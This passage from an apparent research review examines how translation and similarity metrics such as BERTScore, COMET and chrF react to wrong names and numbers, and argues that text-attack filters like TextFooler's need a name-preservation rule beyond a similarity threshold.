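Researchers have tested translation metrics, another family of similarity scores, on names more directly. These metrics estimate a translation's quality, usually by comparing it with a human reference translation. In *DEMETR*, Karpinska, Raj and colleagues (2022) took good machine translations into English and introduced exactly one error into each. Most error types had about 1,000 examples. One error changed the presenter Stephen Colbert to John Oliver. The researchers checked the changes by hand, so a lower score could only be due to the error.

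They first tested whether 14 metrics scored the original translation above the altered one. For critical errors, which include wrong names, wrong numbers and negation, BERTScore did so in 98.1% of cases and COMET, a metric trained on human judgements, in 96.2%. BLEU, which counts overlapping words, did so in 80.3%, partly because it often gave both versions the same score.

These results come from an easier task than the one an attack's filter performs. The metric only had to rank two versions that differed in one place, whereas a filter has to accept or reject a single rewrite in which several words may have changed, so a wrong name must lower the score more than a harmless rewording does. Karpinska and colleagues therefore also measured the size of each drop in score, as a fraction of the drop caused by deleting the whole translation.

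By that measure, the score from COMET-QE, a version of COMET that needs no reference, fell by 0.16 when a name was wrong but by 0.46 to 0.72 when the last word was repeated. BERTScore fell by 0.044 when a number was wrong and by 0.33 when the sentence was put in lower case. Any threshold on such a score that rejected the wrong number would also reject the lower-case sentence.

*ACES* (2022) includes a test of whether translation metrics notice a changed name or number. At its hardest level, the wrong translation is the reference with one name or number changed, while the correct translation uses very different words from the reference. A metric based mostly on shared wording will score the wrong translation higher.

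Searching for the highest score makes such weaknesses worse. *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (2022) used COMET to choose among many sampled translations and found that the chosen ones contained more wrong numbers than those chosen with other metrics. Karpinska and colleagues cite the same study as evidence that COMET is also insensitive to errors in names. An attack that searches for a rewrite above a similarity threshold can exploit its similarity model's weaknesses in the same way.

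In November 2026, *REBEAL* reported much worse failures. It kept the machine translation unchanged and corrupted the reference, for example by having GPT-5.5 replace the names in it. A good metric should then score the translation lower than it does with the correct reference. The table shows how often the score rose instead, averaged over translations from English into German, Chinese and Korean.

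| Metric | All name swaps | Fewest names swapped | Most names swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| chrF | 98% | 100% | 96% |
| BERTScore | 95% | 98% | 92% |
| UniTE | 65% | 77% | 39% |
| xCOMET-XXL | 27% | 38% | 9% |
| MetricX-24-XXL | 23% | 30% | 12% |

Six other kinds of corruption, such as typing errors and added negation, raised the score in at most 14% of cases with any metric. The swaps also changed the ranking of translation systems. With chrF, up to 8 of the 36 pairs among nine systems changed order.

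The chrF figures are hard to believe, however. The score rose by an average of 43 points, on a scale of 0 to 100, when the reference contained a wrong name. Since chrF counts the character sequences that a translation shares with the reference, a wrong name in the reference should reduce the overlap if the translation has the right one.

The altered references must differ from the originals in more than the names. In one example from the dataset, the German reference contains no name and means roughly "When it is charged, I have a runtime of about 4 hours". The version with a supposedly swapped name means "Weber charged it lasts about 4 hours", and most of its words are different. If the altered references came from a different wording that was closer to the machine translations, every metric's score would tend to rise, and the rates in the table would all be too high.

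The same fault could explain why the metrics did worst when the fewest names were swapped, since fewer swaps would do less to offset the closer wording. *REBEAL* therefore adds little reliable evidence on how often metrics miss a changed name. Karpinska and colleagues' hand-checked changes are better evidence, and they suggest that metrics usually lower the score for a wrong name, but often by too little.

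### Would a stricter threshold be enough?

Strict enough thresholds might make a name rule unnecessary. Morris and colleagues' results partly support this. Their judges could see every change and, on average, agreed that the stricter attack preserved the meaning. If the attack had often replaced one city with another, their ratings should have been lower. A strict threshold also doesn't depend on NER software, which can miss a lower-case film title.

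The stricter version of TextFooler also misses some valid rewrites. On 9,595 reviews from the MR training set, the original found 7,382 adversarial examples and the stricter version found 825. Many of the lost examples were bad, but in one test set review, the original changed "passable" to "presentable" to describe a film, which many readers would accept. The stricter version found no rewrite of that review.

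The number of valid rewrites lost is unknown. Morris says, based on the human ratings, that the published attacks preserved the meaning about 65% of the time, but this figure is probably TextFooler's average rating of 3.28 out of 5 expressed as a percentage. The share of rewrites that were valid can't be worked out from an average rating.

The simple calculation shows why no threshold solves the problem. Replacing three words of a 20-word sentence with synonyms that each have a cosine of 0.8 to the original gives a score of 0.97. Replacing "Melbourne" with "Sydney" at the same cosine gives 0.99. A threshold of 0.98 therefore rejects the harmless rewrite and accepts the false one. A threshold of 0.995 rejects both, but it leaves an attack almost no word changes it can make.

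A rule against changing names restricts a rewrite much less than a stricter similarity threshold does, because it leaves all the other words free to change. A check on meaning is still needed, but it no longer has to be strict enough to catch changed names. Language models that check a rewrite's core assertion could do this check, if they prove reliable.

A similarity threshold is even less useful when an attack may change only names. Manchanda and Shivaswamy's renamed plots had average similarity scores between 0.68 and 0.89, so a threshold of 0.9 would reject most of them, even though a new name rarely changes whether a plot is a comedy. Most swaps that passed would be between names with nearly identical embeddings, and these swaps are the least likely to show that a model depends on names.

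They proposed deleting the names from both texts before computing the similarity. On ten sets of three short texts, they measured how well each encoder ranked paraphrases with new names above different stories with the same names. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, the encoders scored between 0.07 and 0.71 with the names in place and between 0.94 and 1.00 without them. An attack that keeps names fixed could therefore compare the names exactly and use the similarity score only for the remaining words. But this would not detect swapped names, as when "Smith sued Jones" becomes "Jones sued Smith".
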